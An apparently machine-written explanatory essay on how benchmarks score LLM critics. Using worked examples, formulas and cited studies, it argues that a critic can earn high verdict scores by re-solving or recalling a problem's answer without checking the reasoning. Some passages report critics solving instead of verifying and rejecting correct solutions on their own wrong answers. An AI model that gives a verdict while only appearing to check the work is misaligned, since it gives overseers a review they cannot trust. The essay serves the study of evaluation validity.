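# Critics that re-solve the problem instead of checking the reasoning

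## What does a critique benchmark ask, and how can a model answer without reading the reasoning?

In research on large language models, a critic is a model that receives a problem and a proposed solution and judges whether the solution is right. Some papers call it a verifier or a judge. The proposed solution, called the candidate solution, may come from another model, a person, or the critic itself. The critic's yes-or-no judgement is called the verdict. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) represents the critic as a function that takes a problem and a solution and returns 1 or 0.

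Researchers compare critics on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test items with a rule for scoring responses. Many of the items are mathematics problems with one known final answer. A critic can solve such a problem itself, or recall the answer, and compare it with the last line of the candidate solution without reading the steps before it. A score the critic gets this way measures how well it solves problems, and the score alone doesn't show which method the critic used.

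### Why people want critics

Developers want critics because they train language models partly on human ratings, which are useful only while the raters can tell good work from bad. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, pointed out that fully checking a piece of code or a factual claim already takes a lot of effort and expertise. They trained models at OpenAI to write criticisms of a text, expecting that people could confirm a fault more easily than find one. In their experiments with summaries of short passages, people who saw the model's criticisms found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't.

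Critics were next tested on code. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) paid contractors to hide subtle bugs in model-written programs and compared critics with human reviewers. The critics caught substantially more bugs, although the reviewers spent a median of about fifty minutes on each example. The critics also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with a critic wrote fuller reviews than people alone and reported fewer nonexistent bugs than the critic alone.

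By late 2025, a critic was reviewing every proposed change to OpenAI's code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) report in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that engineers change their code after 52.7% of the critic's comments. They also warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee of safety. A team that does so relies on the verdict alone, so how the critic reached it matters a good deal.

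### What test designers can ask for

A verdict is the simplest thing to ask a critic for. A program can mark it with little effort by comparing it with the label that the benchmark's makers attached to the candidate solution. The exact question varies. In the prompt that *Critique to Verify* (2025) prints, the critic must analyse the solution and then write "True" if the boxed final answer is correct, so a solution with a bad argument and a correct final answer should get a "True".

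Test designers can also ask for error localisation, which means naming the first faulty step or stating that there is none. *Verify to Amplify* (2026) defines this formally for a solution of L steps. A checker judges each step in turn, taking the problem and all earlier steps as given, and outputs the number of the first step that fails, or infinity if every step passes. The definition uses the first failure because later steps inherit the mistake and may be sound given what came before. Marking this task requires someone who has read the solution. For *Hard2Verify* (2025), a benchmark of difficult open-ended mathematics, human annotators judged every step, and a critic scores by agreeing with them.

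An explanation of what is wrong is the hardest kind of answer to grade, since many different sentences can describe the same fault. McAleese and colleagues dealt with this by having the contractor who planted a bug describe it in writing. Raters saw that description and scored each critique from 1 to 7 on whether it caught the known bug. They gave separate ratings for serious omissions, for invented bugs and trivial complaints, and for overall helpfulness.

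A model can do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. Saunders and colleagues trained the same models both to say whether an answer had flaws and to write the criticism. They found no clear trend of the written criticism catching up with the yes-or-no judgement as the models got larger. They took this to mean that even large models may have relevant knowledge they do not put into words.

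### GSM8K and MATH

Much of the material for critique tests in mathematics comes from two datasets. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, which contains about 8,500 grade-school word problems written by people. Each takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic and comes with a reference solution, which is a correct worked solution in plain language. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, which contains 12,500 harder problems from high-school competitions, across seven subjects and five difficulty levels. These also have full reference solutions, with the final answer in a box.

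GSM8K and MATH were both built to test solvers, and giving each problem a single final answer made that easy. GSM8K answers are whole numbers, which a short program can find and compare, as *Skywork-Math* (2024) notes. MATH answers may be fractions or formulas, so Hendrycks and colleagues set formatting rules (probabilities as simplified fractions, polynomials in decreasing order) that leave one acceptable form for nearly every answer. Even so, changing the matching program can move a model's MATH score by up to 5%, according to *Skywork-Math*.

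The same property is useful for testing critics. A researcher can have models write thousands of candidate solutions and use a program to label each one by its last line, with no human reader. Items labelled this way are answer-labelled items. Cobbe and colleagues used this method from the start. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem, labelled them by final answer alone, and trained a second model to predict the label.

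They also noted that some solutions reach the correct answer through flawed reasoning and so receive the wrong label. Such an error in the reasoning is a right-answer flaw. They worried, too, about what their verifier was learning. A version that scored the solution after every token (a word or fragment of a word) eventually beat one that scored only the finished text. They guessed that the finer scoring pushed the model to judge the reasoning "rather than merely memorizing the correct final answer".

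In 2021 a critic could not have judged many MATH solutions by solving the problems itself, because the models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested answered only 3.0% to 6.9% of them correctly. This shortcut worked more often as models got better at solving problems.

### One flawed solution, three critics

Take an invented problem of the GSM8K kind. A baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls. In the morning she sells three quarters of the rolls at 2 dollars each, and in the afternoon she sells half of the rest at 1 dollar each. How much money does she take? The right answer is 117 dollars. A candidate solution runs as follows:

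1. The baker makes 6 × 12 = 72 rolls.
2. In the morning she sells 54 rolls, for 54 × 2 = 108 dollars.
3. In the afternoon she sells half, which is 72 ÷ 2 = 36 rolls.
4. Those bring in 36 × 1 = 36 dollars.
5. Altogether she takes 108 + 36 = 144 dollars.

One critic checks the steps in order. It accepts steps 1 and 2 and stops at step 3, because "half of the rest" means half of the 18 rolls left over, but the solution took half of all 72. It can give the verdict "incorrect" without working out that the answer is 117.

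Another critic sets the candidate solution aside and solves the problem itself. It gets 117, compares it with the 144 on the candidate's last line, and returns "incorrect". Re-solving means judging a solution by working out one's own answer and comparing it with the candidate's.

Now suppose the problem had been on the internet for years, and a critic had been trained on it and its answer. That critic can produce 117 by recall, without any arithmetic, then detect the mismatch and also return "incorrect".

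A benchmark that scores only verdicts gives all three critics full marks, but their outputs would not be equally useful to a teacher. She would learn from the critic that checked the steps that step 3 is wrong and why, and she could confirm it with one subtraction. The critic that re-solved the problem would give her, at best, a rival solution, and she would still have to work out which solution is right and where the two diverge. The critic that recalled the answer could give her only a number, with no grounds for believing it.

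The critics' verdicts differ when the candidate solution makes a mistake but still reaches the right answer. Suppose it misreads the afternoon sale and has the baker sell all 18 remaining rolls at half of 1 dollar. That brings in 9 dollars, for a total of 117, which is correct. A critic that re-solves the problem or recalls the answer returns "correct", while a critic that checks the steps returns "incorrect". If the benchmark labels the item by its final answer, the critic that checked the steps is marked wrong.

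Some working systems ask for re-solving outright. In *ODSA* (2026) the verifier receives a problem and a final answer with no working at all. Its instructions are to try to refute the answer and, if every attempt fails, to solve the problem itself as confirmation. The baseline prompt in *AgentV-RL* (2026) carries the opposite instruction: inspect the solution step by step and do not re-solve, unless a single small derivation is needed. (The same prompt also directs the critic to use an "Expected Answer" when looking for errors, which rather weakens the ban.)

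Some evidence about what helps human readers comes from fact-checking. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, gave people different kinds of AI help in judging whether sentences from a chatbot were accurate. People relied on the AI too much when the help included its label, explanation and confidence. Search results and quoted evidence alone helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong, at least on the cases where the AI was least sure. Mathematics may differ, but the result suggests that the valuable part of a critique is what the reader can check for herself, which a verdict with a fluent explanation does not necessarily provide.

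### The early benchmarks scored the verdict

Two early benchmarks share the name CriticBench, and both measured critique by the verdict alone. Luo, Lin and colleagues built the one in *Critique Ability of Large Language Models* (2023) from GSM8K and two other datasets, one of programming tasks and one of questions that invite common misconceptions. Google's PaLM-2 models wrote the candidate solutions. The GSM8K part has 1,136 solutions, half correct and half incorrect, labelled only by whether the final number matches the correct answer. To make the incorrect solutions convincing, Luo and colleagues picked ones that ended in the most common wrong answer.

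The critic had to write an analysis of the solution and end with a line giving its verdict. A program read that line, or recorded "correct" if the line was missing. Luo and colleagues ignored the analysis and used the verdict as a proxy for it, citing earlier work that had found a strong correlation between the accuracy of a model's intermediate reasoning and the accuracy of its final answer.

That inference is weaker for critics than for solvers. A solver that reasons badly rarely gets the right number, because there are so many wrong ones. But a verdict has only two possible values, so a critic with a worthless analysis is still right half the time on a balanced set. If the critic re-solves the problem, the inference fails entirely, because the critic can reach a correct verdict without analyzing the candidate solution. Re-solving was already feasible by 2023. In the same paper, GPT-4 working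 alone answers 91.3% of GSM8K problems correctly.

The other benchmark, *CRITICBENCH*, came a few months later and was broader. Lin, Gou and colleagues (2024) tested 17 models on about 3,800 items from 15 datasets, including GSM8K and MATH. They also labelled the items more carefully. After a program had matched the answers, GPT-4 looked for correct answers with incorrect reasoning, and people settled the disagreements. The measure was still binary, and Lin and colleagues defended it while conceding that critique is hard to measure well. They argued that detailed scoring criteria fit only particular tasks, that reliable human marking is expensive, and that GPT-4 makes errors as a marker and cannot fairly mark itself. They called for more nuanced measures in future.

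Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RealCritic*, later tested how well the verdict had served as a proxy for the quality of the analysis. They took 100 MATH problems from Lin and colleagues' benchmark, had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct write critiques, and asked graduate students in science and engineering to read them. The verdict matched the label in 81.3% of cases. In 26.0% of all cases, the verdict matched but the critique was poor, either because it missed the real error in an incorrect solution or because it claimed an error in a correct one. So roughly a third of the right verdicts came with a misleading analysis. This direct test counts against using the verdict as a proxy, though it covers only one critic and a small sample.

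### How the scores work

Plain accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the labels, depends on the mix of items. If 90 of 100 candidate solutions are correct, a critic that accepts everything scores 90%. Researchers therefore often report two rates. The true positive rate is the share of correct solutions that the critic accepts, and the true negative rate is the share of incorrect solutions that it rejects. Balanced accuracy is their average:

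balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2

A critic that accepts every solution has a true positive rate of 100%, a true negative rate of 0% and a balanced accuracy of 50%, the same as a coin toss. Real models behave like this. When Lin and colleagues asked Vicuna-13B to analyse each solution before judging it, the model marked only 4.8% of the solutions as wrong, although 51.63% were, so its true negative rate was at most about 9%.

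Lin and colleagues used an F1 score, which combines two quantities by their harmonic mean, an average that stays low if either quantity is low. Their two quantities were precision (of the solutions the critic rejected, the share that really were wrong) and recall in the statistical sense, which here equals the true negative rate:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This version gives no direct credit for accepting correct solutions. Because 51.63% of the items are wrong, a critic that rejected everything would score about 68. Of the 15 models compared with worked examples in the prompt, only GPT-4 scored higher.

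Step-level tests such as ProcessBench use the name F1 for something else. There the two quantities are the critic's accuracy on correct solutions, where it must report that no step is wrong, and its accuracy on flawed solutions, where it must name the first wrong step exactly:

step-level F1 = 2 × (accuracy on correct) × (accuracy on flawed) / (accuracy on correct + accuracy on flawed)

A critic that scores 90% on correct solutions and 30% on flawed ones gets 45% overall, whereas a simple average would give 60%. A critic that accepts every solution gets zero. On the baker's problem, a critic can detect an error just by comparing 144 with 117, but it gets no credit unless it also names step 3.

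## How high can a critic score by re-solving alone?

A re-solver is a critic that judges every solution by re-solving the problem and never reads the reasoning. Its score on answer-labelled items follows algebraically from its solving rate, p, and the chance, c, that its answer matches the candidate's when both are wrong.

### The basic model

When the candidate's answer is correct, the re-solver accepts it only if its own answer is correct too:

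true positive rate = p

When the candidate's answer is wrong, the re-solver accepts it only if it makes a mistake of its own (probability 1 − p) and ends up with the same wrong answer (probability c). Otherwise the two answers differ and it rejects the solution:

true negative rate = 1 − (1 − p)c

The average of the two rates simplifies to

balanced accuracy = 1 − (1 − p)(1 + c)/2

If p = 0.95 and c = 0.3 (an illustrative value), the true positive rate is 0.95, the true negative rate is 0.985, and balanced accuracy is about 0.97. For a much weaker solver with p = 0.5 and the same c, the rates are 0.50 and 0.85, and balanced accuracy is about 0.68.

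The two rates differ so much at p = 0.5 because a re-solver can reject a wrong solution by getting any different answer, even a wrong one. On the baker's problem, a critic that miscalculates and gets 126 still rejects the candidate's 144, and the benchmark counts that as a success. A re-solver's mistakes therefore show up mostly as rejections of correct solutions.

The formula also bounds balanced accuracy for any c. The upper limit is (1 + p)/2, reached when the critic never repeats the candidate's wrong answer (c = 0), and the lower limit is p, reached when it always does (c = 1). At GPT-4's 2023 solving rate of 91.3% on GSM8K, a re-solver would score between 91% and 96% on answer-labelled items. With c = 0.3, a re-solver with p below about 0.23 does worse than a coin toss, because it rejects most correct solutions and still accepts some wrong ones.

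The value of c depends partly on the form of the answer. If a question has only two possible answers, c = 1, because any two wrong answers must be the same, while wrong answers can easily differ when the correct answer is a large whole number. The value also depends on how the benchmark's makers choose the wrong solutions. Favouring the most common wrong answer, as Luo and colleagues did, should raise c.

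### When the same problems are hard for everyone

These formulas assume that the re-solver's chance of success is the same whether the candidate solution is right or wrong, and that c is the same for every problem. Real problems differ in difficulty, and when one model fails to solve a problem, others often fail too. *Math competitions*, an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, sorted competition problems by difficulty. Several models scored above 95% at each of the easier levels, but the best score at level 6 was GPT-5's 69%. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that models also solved more of the lower-tier problems in FrontierMath, the group's benchmark of very hard problems with answers that a program can check.

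An invented example shows how shared difficulty affects the score. A test has one candidate solution per problem, and half the problems are easy and half are hard. The re-solver and the model that wrote the candidate solutions each get 90% of the easy problems and 10% of the hard ones right, so each has an overall solving rate of 0.5.

Nine in ten of the correct candidates now belong to easy problems, so the re-solver's true positive rate is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, well above its overall solving rate. Nine in ten of the wrong candidates belong to hard problems, where the re-solver usually fails. It solves the problem for only 18% of the wrong candidates, so with c = 0.3 its true negative rate is 1 − 0.82 × 0.3, or about 0.75. Balanced accuracy is 0.79, compared with 0.68 when difficulty wasn't shared.

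Shared difficulty raises the re-solver's score as long as c stays fixed. More of its failures then fall on problems where the candidate is also wrong, and a failure there lowers the score only if the two answers match.

But c may not stay constant, since some problems are hard because they invite a particular mistake. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports an unsolved problem of this kind, though it gives no measured value of c. The problem's author thinks models get it wrong because they make a plausible assumption without trying to prove it. Two models that make the same assumption may well reach the same wrong answer, and each would then approve the other's solution. If c rises to 0.7 in the invented example, the true negative rate falls to 0.43 and balanced accuracy to 0.62. The break-even value of c is about 0.57. The risk is probably greatest when a model judges its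 own solutions, since it is likely to repeat its mistakes.

A test designer can remove the first effect by pairing every problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, so that both sets of solutions have the same mix of problem difficulty, but this doesn't address c.

A re-solver can also try each problem more than once. Epoch AI found that GPT-5's 69% at level 6 came more from unreliability than inability, since the model solved every problem there in at least one of four attempts. With p = 0.69 and c = 0.3, a single attempt gives a balanced accuracy of 0.80. If the critic instead makes two independent attempts and accepts the candidate when either one matches it, the true positive rate rises to 1 − 0.31², or about 0.90, and the true negative rate drops from 0.91 to 0.82. Balanced accuracy rises to 0.86. Real attempts by one model are not fully independent, so the gain would be smaller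 in practice, but a developer can still raise the score somewhat by using more compute, without making the critic any better at checking reasoning.

### Adding right-answer flaws

The re-solver does this well partly because the labels come from final answers. If human readers instead label the candidate solutions, and mark a solution incorrect when its reasoning is wrong anywhere, some fraction f of the incorrect solutions will contain right-answer flaws.

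The re-solver treats the two kinds of incorrect solution very differently. It rejects one with a wrong final answer at the old rate, 1 − (1 − p)c. It rejects one with a right-answer flaw only when it gets the problem wrong itself, which happens with probability 1 − p. Together:

true negative rate = (1 − f)(1 − (1 − p)c) + f(1 − p)

With f = 0.3, p = 0.95 and c = 0.3, the true negative rate is 0.7 × 0.985 + 0.3 × 0.05, or about 0.70, down from 0.985. The true positive rate is still 0.95, so balanced accuracy drops from 0.97 to 0.83.

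Better solving doesn't fix this. A perfect solver with p = 1 accepts every flawed solution that has a right answer, so its true negative rate is exactly 1 − f. The weak solver with p = 0.5 has a higher true negative rate on this test, about 0.75, because it rejects half of those solutions by accident. With c = 0.3, the true negative rate falls as solving improves whenever f is above about 0.23. The better solver still has higher balanced accuracy, because the weak one also rejects half of the correct solutions.

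In the extreme case, every incorrect solution in the test has the correct final answer. Then f = 1, the true negative rate is 1 − p, and balanced accuracy is 0.5, the same as chance, for any p. This is because the final answer no longer helps distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones.

### Adding error localisation

Asking for the first faulty step hurts a re-solver more, at least if it is a crude one. Go back to incorrect solutions that all end in wrong answers, and give each solution eight steps. The re-solver knows that the answer is wrong but has no idea where the mistake is, so it picks a step at random. Its accuracy on flawed solutions is 0.985/8, or about 0.12. Its accuracy on correct solutions is still 0.95. The step-level F1 is then

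2 × 0.95 × 0.12 / (0.95 + 0.12) ≈ 0.22

Picking a step at random is the worst case. If 30% of first errors fall at the same step, a critic that always names that step gets an F1 of about 0.45. Test designers therefore have reason to check where the errors occur in their items.

A re-solver can do much better by also using the intermediate values from its own solution. Solving the baker's problem gives 72 rolls, 54 sold in the morning, 108 dollars, 18 rolls left, 9 sold in the afternoon, 9 dollars, and 117 dollars in total. The flawed candidate has 72, 54, 108, 36, 36 and 144. The first value missing from the critic's own list is 36, in step 3, which is where the mistake is. The critic can find the mistake by matching numbers, without considering what "half of the rest" means.

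Suppose this method identifies the right step 80% of the time when the re-solver solves the problem correctly. Accuracy on flawed solutions is then about 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, and F1 is about 0.84. If the success rate is only 50%, F1 is about 0.63. These rates are hypothetical, but they show that a critic can reach a high step-level F1 without ever evaluating an inference.

Matching values fails when the candidate solution takes a different route from the critic's. A solution could start by pricing all 72 rolls at 2 dollars, which gives 144 dollars, and then take three quarters of that for the morning's sales. This is sound, but 144 appears nowhere in the critic's working. If the solution goes wrong later, the critic will name a step that comes too early. The same problem occurs when the critic takes an unusual route. Epoch AI reports that models solved two FrontierMath problems validly but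 with numerical shortcuts that the problems' author, Jay Pantone, had not intended. The working behind such an answer may share few values with a conventional solution. The method also can't match steps that contain no values, such as an appeal to a theorem whose conditions don't hold.

The same method catches some flaws in solutions that reach the right answer. The baker solution in which all 18 remaining rolls sell at half a dollar contains the value 0.5, which doesn't appear in the critic's own working. To catch such flaws, the critic has to compare steps even when the final answers agree, and it will then reject some correct solutions only because they differ from its own.

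### Does a good verdict require knowledge of the steps?

One argument is that critics learn about the steps anyway, because they need to in order to give good verdicts. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) formalize this argument in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*. They train a critic that writes out its reasoning, labels each step and gives a verdict, and they reward it only for the verdict. They prove a result about how much the written reasoning must reveal about the steps if the verdicts are to be accurate.

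The proof uses information theory, which measures uncertainty in bits. The uncertainty about a variable is its entropy, H, and the outcome of a fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit. Mutual information, I, is the number of bits by which knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another. A vertical bar means "given that one already knows". The variables are:

- R, the model's internal representation of the problem and candidate solution before it writes any reasoning
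- Z, the reasoning it then writes
- Y, the true labels of the steps
- D, the true label of the outcome, correct or incorrect
- P_e, the share of verdicts that are wrong

The result is

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is what the written reasoning reveals about the step labels beyond what R already contained. The first term on the right, which Fan and colleagues call the verification difficulty, is the uncertainty about the outcome that remains before the model starts to reason. The next term, H_b(P_e), is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability P_e, so it is zero for a critic that makes no mistakes and one bit for a critic that guesses. The last term is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if we knew which steps were right. In mathematics this is often small, because valid steps lead to a correct answer and reasoning with an invalid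 step usually doesn't.

The proof has two parts. The first shows that the reasoning Z must contain information about the outcome D. The critic computes its verdict from R and Z, so someone who knows both is at least as well informed about D as someone who knows only the verdict. By Fano's inequality, which links error rates to uncertainty, knowing only the verdict leaves at most H_b(P_e) bits of uncertainty about D. Z must therefore supply at least H(D | R) − H_b(P_e) bits of information about D.

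The second part gets from the outcome to the steps. The information that Z carries about Y and D together can be split in either order, steps first or outcome first, and both ways give the same total:

I(Z; Y | R) + I(Z; D | Y, R) = I(Z; D | R) + I(Z; Y | D, R)

The last term on the right cannot be negative, so dropping it leaves an inequality. The second term on the left cannot exceed H(D | Y, R). Rearranging and substituting the first result gives the bound.

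On a balanced test, the re-solver with p = 0.95 and c = 0.3 gives the wrong verdict 3.25% of the time, and H_b(0.0325) is about 0.21 bits. If R contains no information about the outcome and the step labels fully determine it, the bound implies that the re-solver's reasoning must contain at least 0.79 bits of information about the steps.

The re-solver's working does contain information about the step labels, but little. It ends with 117 and the candidate's ends with 144, which shows that at least one of the candidate's steps is wrong. That is enough to satisfy the inequality. The outcome has only two values, so H(D | R) is at most one bit, and the bound can never guarantee more than one bit about the steps, which a re-solver can supply without locating any error.

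Locating an error takes more information than detecting one. Suppose half of the solutions are correct, and the other half are equally likely to go wrong first at any of eight steps. Detecting whether a solution has an error takes one bit. Locating the error takes another three bits for each flawed solution, or 1.5 bits on average over the whole test, for a total of 2.5 bits. The proof leaves out this additional information when it drops I(Z; Y | D, R), the information the reasoning gives about the steps to someone who already knows the outcome. The theorem allows this term to be close to zero, as it is for a pure re-solver.

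Fan and colleagues state conditions under which their bound weakens. One is that the model can predict the outcome from R before it reasons, which makes the first term small. Recall meets this condition, since a model that remembers the answer may not need any working to see the mismatch. Re-solving doesn't, because the model does that work in Z. The assumption that verification is nontrivial therefore excludes at most recall, not re-solving.

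Flawed solutions that reach the correct answer weaken the bound through its last term. If half of the final answers are still wrong but one flawed solution in six ends in the correct answer, knowing that a solution has a faulty step leaves some doubt about whether its answer is correct. That doubt averages about 0.39 bits over the test if the pattern of errors gives no further clue. For the same error rate, the guarantee shrinks from 0.79 bits to about 0.40.

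In the experiments, rewarding verdicts improved localisation for most of the models tried. The inequality alone does not imply this result, which is evidence about how those models reason.

### Solving rates in late 2026

How much this matters depends on p, which has risen very quickly. *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on recent competitions, already described GSM8K and MATH as largely saturated. FrontierMath was supposed to last longer. Its hardest part, Tier 4, has 43 problems, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* says the upper-end questions in the benchmark take a researcher in the field multiple days. A model answers by submitting a short program that returns a mathematical object, often a whole number. These answers are as easy to compare as those in GSM8K, even though the problems are research-level.

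When FrontierMath Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. By September 2026, AI models had collectively solved every problem in the tier at least once, and Epoch AI declared it saturated. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 97.6% for that model, 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and 83.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

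We can work out how a re-solver would do on a critique test made from these problems even if nobody has built one. The table applies the basic model with c = 0.3 and answer-labelled items.

| Solver and problems | p | True positive rate | True negative rate | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model on Tier 4, July 2025 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 on level 6 competition problems | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.91 | 0.80 |
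| GPT-5.6 Sol on Tier 4 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.89 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 on Tier 4 | 0.878 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| GPT-6 Astra on Tier 4 | 0.976 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

In July 2025 a re-solver would have scored worse than a coin flip on such a test, but fourteen months later its score would have been nearly perfect. The comparison is slightly inexact because Epoch AI revised the problems in between.

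That revision shows that the labels themselves can be wrong. Epoch AI originally estimated that 7% of FrontierMath problems contained errors, but its June 2026 update addressed errors in 42% of them. If an answer key is wrong, a re-solver that finds the true answer will reject solutions marked correct, so p strictly measures agreement with the key.

High solving rates help a re-solver only when there is a final answer to compare. *Beyond Benchmarks*, which describes MathArena's expansion to proofs and research questions, reports that GPT-5.5 reached 98% on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad. That contest asks for proofs, and a proof that has nothing in common with the re-solver's own may still be valid. Solving rates are also far lower on open problems. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems to settle with computer-checked proofs. GPT-6 Astra scored 3% and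 the other four scored zero.

On closed-answer problems, when the solving rate p is near 1, an answer-labelled test can barely distinguish a re-solver from a careful reader. At GPT-6 Astra's solving rate, the re-solver's balanced accuracy is only 1.6 percentage points below a perfect score. On a balanced test of 200 items, chance alone would typically change the re-solver's score by about one percentage point.

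A re-solver may even outscore a critic that checks the reasoning perfectly, because that critic loses marks for rejecting solutions that reach the right answer through flawed reasoning. With p = 0.976 and c = 0.3, the re-solver gets the higher balanced accuracy if more than about 3% of the solutions labelled correct contain such a flaw.

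## Do models in fact re-solve when they are asked to check?

Models sometimes re-solve the problem when they are asked to check a solution. Critics often write out their own answer, and they reject correct solutions when that answer is wrong. But they also accept many wrong solutions that they would probably have caught by solving the problem independently. The formulas assume a critic that only re-solves, so they explain only part of how real critics behave.

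### Critics that start solving

In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) used four reasoning models as critics. These models are trained to write out long working before they answer. The researchers took about 1,000 test items from each of the two hardest parts of ProcessBench and prompted the critics to go through each solution step by step and finish with a boxed "yes" or "no".

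Many outputs contained no usable verdict, and Khalifa and colleagues describe several causes. Sometimes the model tried to solve the problem instead of verifying the solution, which they think probably comes from its training. Other times it kept thinking until it ran out of space, or got stuck in a loop. The table gives the share of unusable outputs before and after a short round of extra training.

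| Critic | OlympiadBench items, before | OmniMath items, before | OlympiadBench items, after | OmniMath items, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 51.4% | 55.1% | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 18.2% | 20.9% | 1.1% | 1.4% |
| R1-Qwen-14B | 13.3% | 18.6% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 7.9% | 10.9% | 15.1% | 7.9% |

These figures don't measure how often the critics re-solved the problem. They combine all the causes, so the share due to overt solving is unknown, and they exclude every critic that solved the problem and then gave a verdict in the right format.

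One of the printed outputs shows how checking and solving can mix. R1-Qwen-14B was judging a solution about an infinite continued fraction. It redid the algebra of step 6, found a mistake there, and concluded that the solution was flawed from that point on. It then also computed the fraction numerically and got about 2.414, while its own algebra had given √2, or about 1.414. The algebra was right, but the model could not reconcile the two numbers and got stuck in a loop, even though it already had grounds for a verdict.

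For the extra training, Khalifa and colleagues had QwQ-32B-Preview write verifications and kept 1,000 in which every step judgement matched a human label. Training on these nearly eliminated unusable outputs in three of the four models. R1-Qwen-14B's F1 score for judging whether OlympiadBench solutions contained a mistake rose from 72.8 to 87.3. So the models could judge solutions much better than their first results suggested. But the examples also taught them the output format, and a critic trained this way may still solve the problem while reaching its verdict.

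Some prompts now forbid the critic from solving the problem, including the one in *AgentV-RL*. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) instructs GPT-5.4 to grade rather than re-solve, and to name the first step that the given conditions don't support. The instruction suggests that its designers expected the critic to re-solve the problem, but it isn't evidence that the critic complied.

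### Correct solutions rejected for a wrong reason

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) come closest to counting how often models re-solve. They had 15 models solve problems from 12 benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and verbal reasoning, and then judge one another's solutions. They prompted the critic to identify mistakes and explain its thinking before giving a verdict, but neither requested nor prohibited a fresh solution.

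In one of their cases, Alice and Bob each have a bag of five balls, one in each of the same five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, Bob moves a random ball back, and the problem asks for the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. Bob draws from six balls, and the contents match if he returns either of the two that share a colour, so the probability is 1/3. The candidate solution gave this answer. GPT-4o, acting as the critic, also counted six possible draws and two favourable ones, but then gave 1/5 as the correct probability and rejected the solution.

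GPT-4o did more than re-solve the problem, since it also read the candidate's steps and approved them. It then overruled them on the basis of its own wrong answer. Qwen2.5-72B did much the same on a logic question, where it called the candidate's reasoning mostly correct but rejected the conclusion in favor of a different answer.

To see how common this was, Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to check whether GPT-4o's critiques of correct solutions included a solution or claim of GPT-4o's own, and if so, whether it contained a mistake. They sampled 5,000 correct solutions at each difficulty level. On hard problems, 39.1% of the critiques that wrongly rejected the solution contained such a mistake. The share was lower on easier problems.

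A pure re-solver rejects a correct solution only when its own answer is wrong, so if GPT-4o had always re-solved in writing, the figure should have been close to 100%, not 39.1%. The other 60.9% of wrongful rejections must have had another cause, such as an invented fault or a misread step, unless GPT-4o solved the problem without writing it down or GPT-4.1-mini missed the mistake. The 39.1% may also include some failed checking, because "a solution or claim" would also cover a critic that disputes one step and gets its own arithmetic wrong. The analysis covers only one critic's rejections of correct solutions, so it can't show what share of all verdicts comes from re-solving.

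### Easier and harder problems

The pattern of errors across problems is a less direct test that doesn't depend on what the critics write. A re-solver's true positive rate equals its solving rate, so it should accept a larger share of correct solutions when problems are easier. Zhou and colleagues found this trend in all three subject areas, measuring difficulty by how often the 15 models solved each problem. But a critic that checks steps should show the same trend, since the steps of a hard problem are harder to follow and easier to doubt.

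A re-solver should also reject more wrong solutions on easier problems, provided that its chance of repeating the candidate's mistake stays the same. The ordinary models' true negative rate, the share of wrong solutions they rejected, had no systematic relation to difficulty. But it was higher on easier problems for two Qwen3 models that Zhou and colleagues tested in thinking mode, in which they write long working before the verdict. Reasoning models may therefore re-solve more than ordinary ones, although longer working also gives a critic more room to check each step.

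Hard verbal reasoning problems provide somewhat better evidence for re-solving. The critics' balanced accuracy on these problems was below 50%. A critic that read the steps but understood nothing should score about 50%, the same as guessing, while a critic that re-solves the problems scores lower if it solves few enough of them.

Most of these problems are multiple choice. If a problem has N options and a model that gets it wrong is equally likely to choose any of the N − 1 wrong ones, then c = 1/(N − 1), and the re-solver's balanced accuracy falls below 50% when its solving rate is below 1/N, the rate for random guessing. With four options, that threshold is 25%. The models solved the hard problems between 10% and 30% of the time on average, so re-solving would put many critics near or below the threshold. But a critic that reads the steps could also do worse than chance if it shares the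 misconception behind the wrong solutions, so the result is evidence of re-solving, not proof.

### Mistakes by stronger models

The hardest result to explain by re-solving comes from comparing solutions written by weak and strong models. Qwen2.5-72B had a true negative rate of 0.68 on wrong mathematics solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.17 on wrong solutions by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues used only problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the difference doesn't come from giving the critic harder problems.

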